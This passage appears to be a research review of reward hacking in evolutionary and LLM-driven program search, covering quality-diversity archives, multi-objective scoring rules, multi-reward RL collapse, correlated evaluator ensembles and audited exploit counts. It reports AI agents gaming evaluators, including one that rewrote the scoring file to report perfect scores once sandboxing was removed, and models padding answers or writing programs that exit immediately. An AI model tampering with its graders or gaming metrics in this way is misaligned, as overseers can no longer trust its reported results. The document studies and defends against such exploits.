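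Anyone counting exploits in an archive could make the mistake that Hodjat's team avoided. Small size, a sudden jump in score or strange code is a reason to check a program, but only a test of its intended value can show that it is an exploit. Most software has too many possible inputs to test them all. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, who built GenProg, note in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025) that for any partial set of tests, some program can pass them all and still fail to do the full job. They also describe a GenProg repair that looks worse than it is. GenProg stopped an attack on a directory server by deleting a loop that checked very large request tags. The deletion limited the tags to 127 values, but the server defines only 30, so in practice it behaved exactly as it did with the developers' own fix.

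The intended value can also depend on where a program will run. Hodjat's short program would probably fail on a system that applied its rules in a different order. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that told two signals apart perfectly, but it would have been a poor design to manufacture because it did so only on the chip he had used and at the temperature of his laboratory.

### Search methods and missing lineages

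The collection strongly supports the claim that evolution readily finds exploits, but offers almost no support for the claim that archives retain more of them. Most of its exploits came from searches that pursued a single score. In one example, a team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary algorithm, with no archive, to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The algorithm found a sequence of moves after which the game failed to advance to the next level and kept awarding points, which raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

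The fact that only two of the anecdotes involve MAP-Elites also doesn't show that archives are safer. The algorithm was only a few years old when the organisers sent out their call, while some of the stories date from the early 1990s. Clune, one of the organisers, had also helped to invent it, which may have affected which stories reached the collection. The other cases don't form a clean comparison group either. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008), which the collection cites for Krčah's jumping creatures, describes an algorithm that sorts designs into species to protect new ones. His search may therefore have sheltered unusual designs much as an archive does.

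The anecdotes are also weak evidence on whether later programs build on exploits, because they rarely trace a program's ancestry. Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs, comes close to showing this. It produced parasites that used their neighbours' copying code, and then hyper-parasites that took processor time from the parasites. But these programs exploited one another rather than an evaluator, which Tierra did not have.

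The collection's best record of stepping stones shows how a legitimate ability evolved. Richard Lenski and colleagues studied how digital organisms evolve the ability to tell whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, the hardest task in their environment. About half of the populations managed it, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In several cases the line of descent passed through harmful mutations, two of which cut an organism's fitness in half, before a later mutation completed the function. Low-scoring ancestors can therefore be essential to a complex ability, even in a search without a quality-diversity archive. The same could be true of a complex exploit, but none of the exploit stories includes a comparable lineage. Ofria tracked his organisms' lineages to remove the cheats, but the account doesn't reconstruct how their tricks evolved.

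## The case that diversity keeps honest solutions alive

In MAP-Elites, a new solution can replace only the one in its own cell. This rule protects exploits, but it also protects honest solutions from being replaced by exploits in other cells. When cheating scores higher than doing the job properly, a search for the single highest score will end up with a cheat if it finds one. A designer who discovers an exploit in a MAP-Elites archive may still have honest solutions elsewhere in it.

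This defence depends on how the archive sorts solutions. A legitimate solution is safe from an exploit if the exploit behaves differently enough to land in another cell, or if it lands in the same cell but scores no higher. Otherwise the archive replaces the legitimate solution once the search finds the exploit, just as a search for the single best solution would. The defence also assumes that the search finds a legitimate solution.

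### Two small worlds with a way to cheat

Nilsen's master's project at the University of Oslo, *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* (2021), tested the argument directly. Lehman had earlier suggested a different safety use for quality-diversity algorithms, which was to generate varied situations that expose flaws in trained systems.

The experiments used two gridworlds, simple worlds made of squares, from a set that DeepMind released for AI safety research. A small neural network moves an agent up, down, left or right at each of 100 steps, and the search evolves networks to collect more reward. Each world also has a safety score, which counts only what the agent achieves in the intended way. The algorithms had no access to this score, so Nilsen could use it afterwards to see which agents had tampered.

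In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent can push a diamond and three rocks around. At each step it gains a point if the diamond is in a goal area and loses a point for every rock there. Two switches can reverse these rules:

reward per step = D × s₁ + R × s₂

safety score per step = D − R

Here D and R are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal. The multiplier s₁ starts at 1 and s₂ at −1, and stepping on a switch changes the sign of one of them. The best legitimate strategy, pushing the diamond into the goal and ignoring everything else, earns 93 points. An agent that flips the rock switch and then pushes all four objects into the goal can earn 300. Once all four are there, each step adds 4 to its reward and subtracts 2 from its safety score.

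In Tomato Watering, the agent waters dry plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns 0.02 points per step for each plant that appears watered. One square makes every plant appear watered to the agent. Going straight there and staying put earns about 54 points, whereas agents that other researchers trained to maximise the safety score got around 15. An agent that cheats still gets some safety score, because some plants start out watered and each of them adds about 0.6 points on average if the agent never walks over it.

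The worlds also differ in how hard it is to cheat. Cheating in Rocks and Diamonds takes more skill than doing the intended task, but in Tomato Watering it takes only a short walk. Every algorithm that used the reward found the cheat with the highest reward in Tomato Watering within 100 evaluations.

Nilsen compared four algorithms, with ten runs of one million evaluations each. NEAT, an established method for evolving neural networks, selects on reward but makes groups of similar networks share their rewards, which stops one group from taking over. Novelty search ignores reward. The other two, novelty search with local competition and MAP-Elites, are quality-diversity methods. All four used the same mutations.

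### What each search kept

NEAT kept no good legitimate solutions in either world. In Rocks and Diamonds, its populations started with some decent safety scores, but the best score fell to about 0 and the average to about −50. Keeping a variety of networks didn't help, because very different networks can produce the same behaviour.

For the other algorithms, Nilsen first used descriptors designed for each task. The descriptor in Rocks and Diamonds recorded where the diamond and rocks ended up. In all ten runs, both quality-diversity methods found the best legitimate solution and still had it at the end. Novelty search also found it in every run, although some runs lost it for a while.

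The rules of this world help explain the result. When the diamond is in the goal and the rocks are outside, the switches are nearly useless, because one turns the diamond's reward into a penalty and the other has no rocks to act on. The highest-reward cheats leave rocks in the goal, so they usually land in other cells. Each MAP-Elites cell covered about 81 possible arrangements, so the separation was imperfect, but it was enough to keep the legitimate solution.

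Exploits still spread through these populations. For both quality-diversity methods, the average reward rose and the average safety score fell throughout the runs. By the end, most agents had high rewards and low safety scores. The archives kept the legitimate solution, but exploits filled much of the remaining space.

In Tomato Watering, the descriptor recorded how many plants the agent actually watered and how many different squares it visited. The quality-diversity methods kept agents that did a reasonable job, with typical best safety scores of just over 13, compared with about 5 for NEAT. But they didn't reliably reach 15, and the number of agents that tampered kept growing. MAP-Elites also had the advantage of holding up to 3,600 agents, compared with 200 for NEAT. Because plants dry out at random, a larger population is more likely to contain a lucky high score.

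Progress on the intended task also stalled early. Nilsen suggests that easy cheating removed the pressure to evolve capable agents, so the searches may have missed stepping stones to better watering. Parent sampling could have the same effect. If 90 of 100 elites tamper, uniform sampling picks a tampering parent 90% of the time. Both explanations are plausible, but confirming them would require running the same searches without the tampering square, which Nilsen didn't do.

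The comparison with NEAT doesn't completely isolate the effect of diversity either. NEAT replaces most of its population every generation, whereas novelty search with local competition replaces agents much more selectively. Some of NEAT's losses may come from discarding solutions quickly. Population size can't explain the gap between these two methods, since both used 200 agents.

### How the descriptor affects what survives

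Task-specific descriptors require the designer to know which differences matter. Nilsen therefore repeated the experiments with descriptors that could apply to any task of this kind. Novelty search and novelty search with local competition compared the agents' full sequences of 100 moves. MAP-Elites uses a grid, which can't handle that many dimensions, so it counted how often an agent made each of the four possible moves.

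The table gives the highest safety score in the final population, taking the median of the ten runs.

| World | Method | Task-specific descriptor | Generic descriptor |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rocks and Diamonds | Novelty search | 93 | 0 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Novelty search with local competition | 93 | 93 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | MAP-Elites | 93 | 93 |
| Tomato Watering | Novelty search | 11.2 | 8.9 |
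| Tomato Watering | Novelty search with local competition | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Tomato Watering | MAP-Elites | 13.5 | 11.7 |

The generic descriptors worked fairly well for the quality-diversity methods in Rocks and Diamonds, but the medians don't show some losses. The test statistics in the thesis imply that, for each of these methods, two of the ten runs ended without the best legitimate solution. Safe solutions also became rarer as the runs went on, so longer runs might have lost more of them.

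Surprisingly, the final populations contained a larger share of legitimate agents than with the task-specific descriptor. There, MAP-Elites keeps only one agent for each group of final positions, and few groups have the diamond in the goal and the rocks outside it. Many combinations of moves can produce that result, so a grid based on moves has room for more legitimate agents.

The same flexibility was harmful in Tomato Watering. An agent can stay on the tampering square by walking into a wall, and it can vary its moves without changing the outcome. When novelty search with local competition used the generic descriptor, every agent in all ten final populations tampered. The agents counted as diverse because their moves differed, even though they all used the same exploit.

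MAP-Elites did better, but Nilsen still counts the result as a failure. Its average reward approached 30, about twice what a good legitimate agent earns, and its best safety score was significantly lower than with the task-specific descriptor. A smaller archive may explain some of this drop. The four move counts always add up to 100, so agents could reach only about 800 of the 10,000 cells in the generic grid.

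These results create a problem for the defence, because the descriptor that worked in Tomato Watering counted the plants the agent really watered. A designer who can measure this could put it in the score, and the tampering square would then earn nothing. Nilsen accepts that this descriptor may be "unrealistically task-specific", but argues a human supervisor would naturally look at such things.

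A descriptor can still be useful when designers know which features matter but not how to reward them, and this is where the case for archives is strongest. Rocks and Diamonds is closer to this situation, since the final positions show what happened but not which arrangement is best. When designers already know how to measure the intended value, fixing the evaluator is simpler.

Solutions can also exploit the descriptor itself. Nilsen warns that an agent able to change its reward function might also change the function that measures its behaviour. An agent doesn't need to tamper with the descriptor if it is easy to satisfy in an unintended way. *AI Finds A Way* describes a search for different ways to make a simulated humanoid walk, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. After the researchers removed a rule that ended a trial when the humanoid fell, it learned to slide on its hips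 with its feet almost always off the ground.

Language models have exploited measures of diversity in a similar way. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for answering maths questions correctly and varying its responses. It learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses look different. When the researchers gave less credit for diversity to responses that had little to do with the question, the model switched to random text that seemed related.

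*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) limits this problem by giving credit for diversity only to responses that pass a quality threshold. This should exclude responses that are merely strange, but it wouldn't exclude a reward exploit whose score passes the threshold.

### Finding a legitimate solution among the cheats

In 2023 the Oslo team published a simple procedure for finding a legitimate solution in an archive when the top one cheats. The user works down the archive in order of reward, testing each solution until a legitimate one appears. The team tried this on the final populations of both quality-diversity methods with task-specific descriptors. They accepted a solution if its reward matched its safety score in three separate evaluations, and they found an acceptable one in every population. When evaluations take a lot of time or compute, this procedure can require much less of it than running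 the search again.

The procedure assumes that the user can recognise a cheat. The gridworlds have a hidden safety score that makes this easy, but most real tasks have no such score. The cheats also come first, so the test must reject every one of them before it reaches a legitimate solution. Suppose 60 exploits rank above the best legitimate solution and the test has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The chance of rejecting all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 5%. With a 1% miss rate, it is still only about 55%. If the exploits all use the same trick, the errors won't be independent, and a test that misses the trick will probably accept the first one. Repeating the test doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent that cheats in half of its evaluations has a one in eight chance of behaving properly in three evaluations.

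Exploits are often difficult to detect in program search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied people using AlphaEvolve, reports that reward exploits were common and hard to foresee. One program created its own type of list and changed what the list's length meant. A language model reviewed experiments before they started and caught many familiar flaws in their evaluators, but exploits still appeared regularly during the searches.

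A simple score cutoff is sometimes enough to filter out exploits. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* reports that, when researchers inspected cloud-scheduling programs by hand, the best genuine ones scored about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, so they discarded everything above 0.015. This cutoff is easy to apply, but it would also discard a real breakthrough, and it misses any exploit that scores below it.

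In program search, the closest equivalent to the Oslo procedure comes from *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. On the transaction-scheduling task, the researchers credited each run with its best program that scheduled all 300 transactions. They went through each run in order and re-tested a program only if it would beat the best valid one so far. This took about six tests per run instead of 200. However, they dropped three runs because the exploit filled the entire upper part of the archive.

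That audit used logs of everything the search had produced, which points to a limit of the argument for archives. A complete log keeps every legitimate program, even when the search optimizes for a single best score. The advantage of an archive over a log is that the search can keep using those programs as parents, so they have a chance to improve.

Whether diversity keeps honest solutions alive depends on how the search picks parents. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) describes a search whose archive admits every valid program, whatever its score, so an exploit can't push out a legitimate program. But the search favours high scorers as parents, so it could still choose an exploit most of the time.

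### From small neural networks to programs

Nilsen's experiments do not seem to have been directly replicated, and the gridworlds differ from program search in several ways, most importantly in how widely an exploit works. In Rocks and Diamonds, the best cheat required rocks in the goal, which left other archive cells safe. A trick that works in almost any program, such as one that exploits a missing check, might work in every cell. The Tomato Watering results suggest that a generic descriptor offers little protection against an easy exploit of this kind.

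Exploits can also spread more easily than in the gridworlds, because a language model can copy code from one program to another. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island has a language model agent that can read any program in the archive, including those from other islands. This access also lets useful legitimate code spread.

Program searches are also often smaller, with only a few hundred attempts in total, whereas MAP-Elites averaged at least 100 evaluations per cell in Nilsen's experiments. Such a short search may not find a strong legitimate program for the archive to preserve. But exploits also have less time to spread, and in the gridworlds they were still spreading late in the runs.

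*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* shows that extra diversity can fall short. It reports four searches of 500 iterations each, with 9 or 12 islands and populations of 400 or 600. Two ended with an exploit as the best program. These programs were supposed to discard 88% of the stored data but kept all of it, so they scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the language model gets without discarding anything. After the researchers corrected the flaw, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. None of the four searches found the kind of program that had scored 84.5 legitimately in earlier work.

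This shows that more islands and larger populations don't guarantee a good alternative to the exploit. It doesn't refute the argument for archives, which doesn't claim that the top scorer will be legitimate. Nilsen's strongest results came from a world where the legitimate solution was simpler than the cheat, so the search could find it early and then only had to keep it. Many programming tasks are closer to Tomato Watering, because skipping the work is easier than doing it well.

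*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about generalising from a few test worlds. It used search to design extra rewards for a learning agent rather than to build an archive. The chosen reward helped on the training tasks and on one new task. But when the researchers added a reset action that was absent during the search, the agent did worse than one trained on the task reward alone.

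## The case that several weak objectives are harder to game than one score

Another proposed defence is to give each program several scores. A program that fools one check may fail the others, so a few imperfect checks could be harder to fool together than any one alone. Whether this works depends mostly on how the search combines the scores, because some rules require a program to do well on every check, while others reward it for excelling on just one.

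### Where the claim comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests combining several rewards as a possible way to prevent reward hacking, because the combination "may be more difficult to hack and more robust". The rewards could be separate physical implementations of one formula, or different proxies for the same informal goal. Designers could average them, take the minimum or take quantiles. The four-sentence passage cites no test of the idea against hacking, and it ends with the caveat that some bad behaviours may affect all the rewards in a correlated way. A 2017 blog summary of the paper, also titled *Concrete problems in AI safety*, lists as an assumption that a "basket of rewards" is harder to hack, but omits the caveat.

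Separate implementations of one reward formula help if a program breaks one copy, but not if the formula measures the wrong thing. Different proxies help with a badly chosen measure, but if they all run in the same process, a program that tampers with that process can change all of them.

Novikov and colleagues report that when AlphaEvolve optimises several metrics, results often improve on the one metric the user cares about. They suggest that programs that excel on different metrics tend to have different structures, so showing the language model a mixture of them leads it to propose more varied programs. This claim isn't about exploits, and it could be true even if every metric were easy to game. A varied set of examples could also include varied exploits.

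### Passing every check or any one of them

Suppose a program that does none of its intended job has a probability p of fooling each of k independent checks. If it has to fool all of them, its chance is

p^k

If fooling any one of them is enough to earn a place, its chance is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 5, these come to 0.00001 and about 0.41. If a search tries 500 such programs, the chance that any of them passes all five checks is about 0.5%, but about 205 would pass at least one. Adding checks makes the first rule stricter and the second more lenient.

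The first figure depends heavily on the checks failing independently. If 1% of these programs hit a flaw that all five checks share, the chance of fooling all five is about 0.01, a thousand times higher than before. A search that tries 500 programs then has a 99% chance of finding at least one that fools them all. Amodei and colleagues warned about this kind of correlated failure.

AlphaEvolve has an optional feature that works like the stricter rule. Users can arrange tests in stages, and a program reaches the harder stages only if it does well enough on all the earlier ones. Novikov and colleagues describe this as a way to drop weak programs quickly. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity. The user can either add this grade to the other scores or discard programs that fail it. Only discarding them prevents a program from making up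 for a bad grade with high scores on other measures.

### One exploit under four rules

Suppose an honest program scores (0.7, 0.6, 0.6) on three objectives, and an exploit scores (0, 5, 0) because the second objective has a bug. The table shows how they compare under four rules.

| Rule | Honest program | Exploit | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.63 | 1.67 | Exploit wins |
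| Average with each score capped at 1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | Honest program wins |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0 | Honest program wins |
| Pareto front | On the front | On the front | Both stay |

The average fails because one huge score outweighs two zeros. Capping fixes this, but it doesn't stop an exploit that also completes part of the task. A program that scores (0.5, 1, 0.5) by faking only the second objective has a capped average of 0.67, so it beats the honest program. Amodei and colleagues list capping as a separate defence. They say it rules out strategies with extreme rewards, but a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could still close its eyes.

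The minimum is stricter, but a program can sometimes beat it by fooling only one check. Suppose a program legitimately earns 0.8 and 0.7 on the first two objectives but only 0.1 on the third. If it fakes a score of at least 0.7 on the third, its minimum rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and it beats the honest program. The p^k calculation applies only to programs that do none of the work themselves.

A program is on the Pareto front if no other program scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. An honest program could remove the exploit from the front only by scoring at least 5 on the second objective, which may be impossible. Capping scores at 1 changes the exploit's scores to (0, 1, 0), so an honest program with (0.7, 1, 0.6) would remove it. No honest program in the example has reached the cap, so the exploit stays on the front.

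Extra objectives also make it harder to remove programs from a Pareto front in general. If scores are random and independent, the chance that one program beats another on all k objectives is 1/2^k, or one in four for two objectives and one in 32 for five.

### Why an archive of specialists is easy to enter

An archive that keeps the best program on each objective uses the lenient rule, because a program needs only one record score to enter. It would keep the exploit in the example as the best program on the second objective, even with zeros on the other two. MAP-Elites is similarly lenient even with a single score, because programs compete only within their own cell. This leniency also admits specialists that don't exploit the scoring but that a rule based on each program's lowest score would reject.

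Lexicase selection, an established way to choose parents in program evolution, also favours specialists. Each time it picks a parent, it orders the objectives randomly, keeps only the programs that do best on the first, and uses the other objectives to break ties. Between the honest program and the exploit, it would pick the exploit whenever the second objective came first, which is a third of the time.

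A designer can use a lenient rule to fill the archive and a strict one to choose the final program. In the example, choosing by the minimum would give the user the honest program. But the exploit would stay in the archive, so several objectives can protect the user from an exploit without stopping it from spreading.

### Weighted sums and easy points

Many systems add the scores together. Google Cloud warns AlphaEvolve users of two risks with this approach. If the objective is a weighted sum of three sub-scores, the search may raise one that is easy to improve and ignore the other two. If the objective is a score minus a penalty for breaking a constraint, the search may favor solutions that break the constraint because their total is higher despite the penalty. Google suggests reducing the weight of the inflated sub-score, which may take two or three trial runs, or raising the penalty substantially.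 It doesn't say how often either problem occurs.

Reducing a weight works only against exploits of limited size. In the example, if the second objective has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, the exploit scores 5w and the honest program scores 0.65 − 0.05w, so the exploit loses once w falls below about 13%. If the same bug could produce a score of 50, w would have to be below about 1.3%, and the second objective would hardly count even for honest programs. Penalties have the same problem. If an honest program scores 60 and one that breaks a constraint scores 90, a penalty of 31 is enough, but if a bug raises the second score to 900, the penalty has to exceed 840. Google Cloud also suggests telling the model that solutions that break the constraint are invalid whatever they score. An evaluator that enforces this needs no penalty, although a program could still break the constraint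 and pass the check. For flaws in the evaluator, the guidance recommends validating the winners on held-out data and checking the code in various ways.

The best measurements of this problem come from reinforcement learning, where training changes the language model itself and there is no archive. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that earns one reward for correct answers and another for something easier, such as brevity. The model can answer in two ways:

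- A quick answer always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability η.
- A careful answer is brief with probability η and correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ, where ρ measures how often careful work succeeds.

In both cases, η is the chance of earning both rewards. Let f(1,0) be the combined reward for one success and f(0,0) the reward for none. If the combining rule treats the two rewards alike, the quick answer's expected advantage is

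(1 − η)(1 − ρ) · [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

This is positive whenever careful work sometimes fails, the two rewards don't always come together, and one success earns more than none. For example, suppose η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the rewards are added. The quick answer is correct 10% of the time and earns 1.1 on average, while the careful answer is correct 91% of the time and earns 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that in their idealised version of a common training method, the model ends up always giving the quick answer, even if neither reward is flawed and the model starts out preferring the careful answer.

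Their proof doesn't cover the minimum, because under that rule an answer that earns one reward scores the same as an answer that earns neither. But the minimum doesn't favour careful answers either, because both kinds of answer earn both rewards with probability η and so have the same expected score. If no answer can earn both, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing. An evolutionary search that uses the minimum could have similar trouble early on, when no program does well on every objective and the scores don't show which failures are promising.

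Li and colleagues instead give credit for the easy reward only when the answer also earns the more trustworthy one. To identify the more trustworthy reward, they briefly train on each reward separately and pick the one that changes the model least, which was correctness in every setting they tested. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to give short, correct answers to maths problems. When the rewards were simply added together, at least one of four attempts was correct on 22.0% of problems, compared with 58.1% under their rule. Their rule also made answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone. In other runs that treated the rewards alike, models rewarded for fast code learned to write programs that exited immediately without solving anything.

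They also found that reducing the easy reward's weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. This suggests caution about choosing fixed weights after a few trial runs, although it may apply less to AlphaEvolve, which searches over programs and doesn't retrain its model. Another common remedy is to put all the rewards on the same scale. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that this consistently avoided reward hacking in translation, instruction following and a simple decision problem, but Li and colleagues found that the same method still collapsed in their tests.

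Other researchers have seen the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward was the sum of five components. Around step 1,302 of training, its accuracy was falling while its scores for good behaviour kept rising. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths model rewarded equally for accuracy, correct formatting and short answers. Between steps 35 and 40, its total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while its accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By the end of training, its average accuracy on three benchmarks had dropped from 55.9% to 37.5%.

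Yuan and colleagues then shifted weight during training towards whichever rewards were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. Accuracy rose to 60.7%, but the average of the three scores was 66.8, down from 75.4 under fixed weights. Anyone who chose between the two models by the average would have picked the less accurate one. The result didn't hold for every model, as a weaker maths model improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with fixed weights.

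Adding rewards doesn't always cause a collapse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model for answers that an evaluator model judged correct and between 200 and 500 characters long. The answers shrank by almost half, with no significant loss of accuracy. The lower limit may have helped, because a bare guess would have been too short to count.

These experiments mostly combine different goals, since brevity and formatting aren't measures of correctness. They show that a summed score can reward the wrong thing, but they don't really test whether several proxies for one goal are harder to game than a single proxy. Ensembles, in which several evaluators judge the same quality, come closer to testing this.

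### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical case for ensembles. If a proxy reward is close enough to the true reward on average, improvements on the proxy carry over to the true reward. Averaging several reward models can bring the proxy closer, by an amount that depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use a standard formula for this. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

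J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 1.8. Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the errors they share, so a unanimous panel can still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't identify these shared errors without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

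They also tested how well different panels chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges and overstated the quality of their choice by less. No way of combining the five judges' scores was reliably better than a plain average at picking correct answers. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, but the average picked one for 10.0% of problems and the minimum for 10.8%. The minimum's clear advantage in the four-rule example therefore doesn't carry over to judges that make similar mistakes. However, differences between the ways of combining scores may have been hard to detect, because the answers came from a small model that solved only 3% of the problems it attempted.

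Choosing among 32 finished answers puts much less pressure on judges than training a model on their verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested such training with the average verdict of four evaluators, one of which was the model itself. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. After longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator. The model had found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

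Showing a single evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training problems prevented most of the collapse, and showing it 10% kept accuracy stable. This helped much more than using four evaluators that had to guess. Many program searches can do something similar by checking a few cases exactly.

### A perfect result that was false

*Harmony Harness*, by Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), offers evidence from an evolutionary search that rewrites the software around a language model, including its prompts, tools and control logic. In one set of experiments, the model had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. On the 30 tasks used for the search, code written with the original software passed its tests 66.7% of the time (functionality), blocked a known attack 56.7% of the time (security), and did both 46.7% of the time.

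The search keeps one version of the software for each of several preferences between the two objectives. To compare versions, it finds each one's worst weighted shortfall from the best scores so far:

max over j of λⱼ · |zⱼ − fⱼ|

Here fⱼ is a version's score on objective j, zⱼ is the best score any version has reached on that objective, and λⱼ is the objective's weight under that preference. The version with the smaller worst shortfall wins. This rewards improvement on the weaker objective, much as the minimum does, but only if the scores have a ceiling. With the uncapped scores from the four-rule example and equal weights, the exploit raises the best score on the second objective to 5. The honest program then falls 4.4 short on that objective, while the exploit's worst shortfall is 0.7, so the exploit wins. If the scores are capped at 1, the honest program wins. Yu and colleagues use pass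 rates, which can't exceed 100%.

Yu and colleagues' full system reached 93.3% for security and met both requirements on 76.7% of tasks. A weighted sum gave 73.3% and 70.0%, and a fixed security threshold gave 60.0% for both. They explain that the threshold provides no incentive to improve security further once a version passes it. However, the gap between 76.7% and 70.0% is two tasks out of 30. The figures also measure the quality of the software rather than how often it cheated.

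Software can also score well on two objectives overall but often fail to meet both on the same task. If 70% of solutions work and 70% are secure, as few as 40% may be both. When Yu and colleagues evolved the software for security alone, it scored 70.0% for functionality and 66.7% for security but met both requirements on only 46.7% of tasks, the same share as before evolution. Checking both requirements on the same task avoids this problem.

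Yu and colleagues also describe a variant that reported 100% for functionality, for security and for both together. They inspected the winning version's records and found that its code wasn't secure. The language model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any change that didn't lower functionality. The case shows that a solution can score perfectly on two objectives without having the qualities they are supposed to measure. It isn't a failure of the shortfall rule, because the search measured security but didn't use it to decide which changes to keep. Yu and colleagues blame the use of scores from the tasks the search was optimising, and conclude that any acceptance rule, including their own, needs checking on held-out tasks.

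This variant ran with defences against tampering in place. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues removed the isolated container and the step that restored the scoring files. The agent immediately targeted the file that computed the scores, and the run reported 100% on every measure. Adding more objectives to the same file wouldn't have helped, because the agent could control all of them by compromising that one program. In the four-rule example, a program that could set its own scores to (5, 5, 5) would win under the average, the capped average and the minimum, and would remove the honest program from the Pareto front.

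## How exploits have spread in program search with language models

The most detailed counts of exploits in program search come from *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, for which Tal Oved and colleagues at IBM Research analysed 600 runs. They wanted to know how much evolutionary search improves on independent sampling, in which a language model writes every program from the task description alone. Because they compared the best program from each run, they checked whether those programs performed the task, re-running them when the logs weren't enough to tell.

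The runs covered five tasks and three search methods, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each pairing of task and method. GPT-5 mini wrote the programs. OpenEvolve used its islands and archive, AdaEvolve adapted its search during each run, and EvoX also evolved the rule that selects parents.

### How often an exploit won

On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, an exploit that gave it 5.06 times the score that independent sampling achieved at the same cost. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, AdaEvolve's ratio fell to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's ratio stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs had scheduled every transaction.

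The table shows how often the best program in a run failed a direct check. The PRISM task is to schedule requests to a language model, the Cloudcast task is to plan data transfers across a cloud network, and the last two tasks are geometry problems.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs won by such a program |
|---|---|---:|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
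| PRISM | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Understated transfer prices | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

Re-running a program doesn't expose every exploit. The Cloudcast evaluator calculates the cost of a plan from network data that the program itself submits, so a program that understates the prices in that data gets the same false score every time. Oved and colleagues caught these programs by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

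The two geometry tasks served as controls because their evaluators check the output before scoring it. All three search methods ran on them with the same model and the same number of iterations, and none of the winning programs was an exploit. Geometry problems differ from scheduling in other ways, but the result suggests that a search with an archive doesn't produce exploits unless there is a gap in the evaluator's checks.

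People often run a search many times and keep the highest score, so even a low rate of exploits per run can make an exploit the likely result. At a rate of 3 in 120, someone who ran the transaction task 40 times would have about a 64% chance of ending up with one. On PRISM, ten runs would give an 87% chance if nobody checked how many requests the programs answered.

The differences between search methods are harder to interpret. EvoX had no winning exploits on transaction scheduling, but there were only three cases in all 120 runs, and the chance that all three would fall outside EvoX's 40 runs by luck is about 29%. The difference between models could also be due to chance. When Oved and colleagues repeated the task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they audited scheduled every transaction. But if the two models were equally prone to this exploit, all three cases would still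 come from GPT-5 mini about 13% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced three winning Cloudcast programs that understated their prices. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash found a different exploit on the same task, which was to search the running functions for the evaluator. Changing the model may therefore change which exploit appears without making the evaluator safer.

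### Copies within a single run

In the transaction-scheduling run whose 69 best programs all used the same exploit, more than a third of all programs reached the exploit's score. The other runs help show whether these programs inherited the exploit or the model kept rediscovering it.

An exploit that outscores every legitimate program wins any run in which it appears. Exploits won only 3 of the 120 runs, which produced about 24,000 programs in total. If the model found the exploit independently at a constant rate, that would be about one discovery per 8,000 programs, or 0.025 per 200-program run. At that rate, 69 independent discoveries in one run would be practically impossible. Nearly all of the copies must have come from earlier programs in that run, either because the model edited a parent that had the exploit or because it copied code from another program in its prompt. The model might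 also have repeated the same mistake because the programs shared some unusual structure, but they would have inherited that structure too.

This is good evidence that exploits spread. It is weaker evidence of how many cells they occupy at once, because the 69 programs are ones the run generated, and some may have replaced others in OpenEvolve's population, which held only 40 programs in these experiments. But the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive in the three affected runs, so it must have displaced or outranked the best legitimate programs there.

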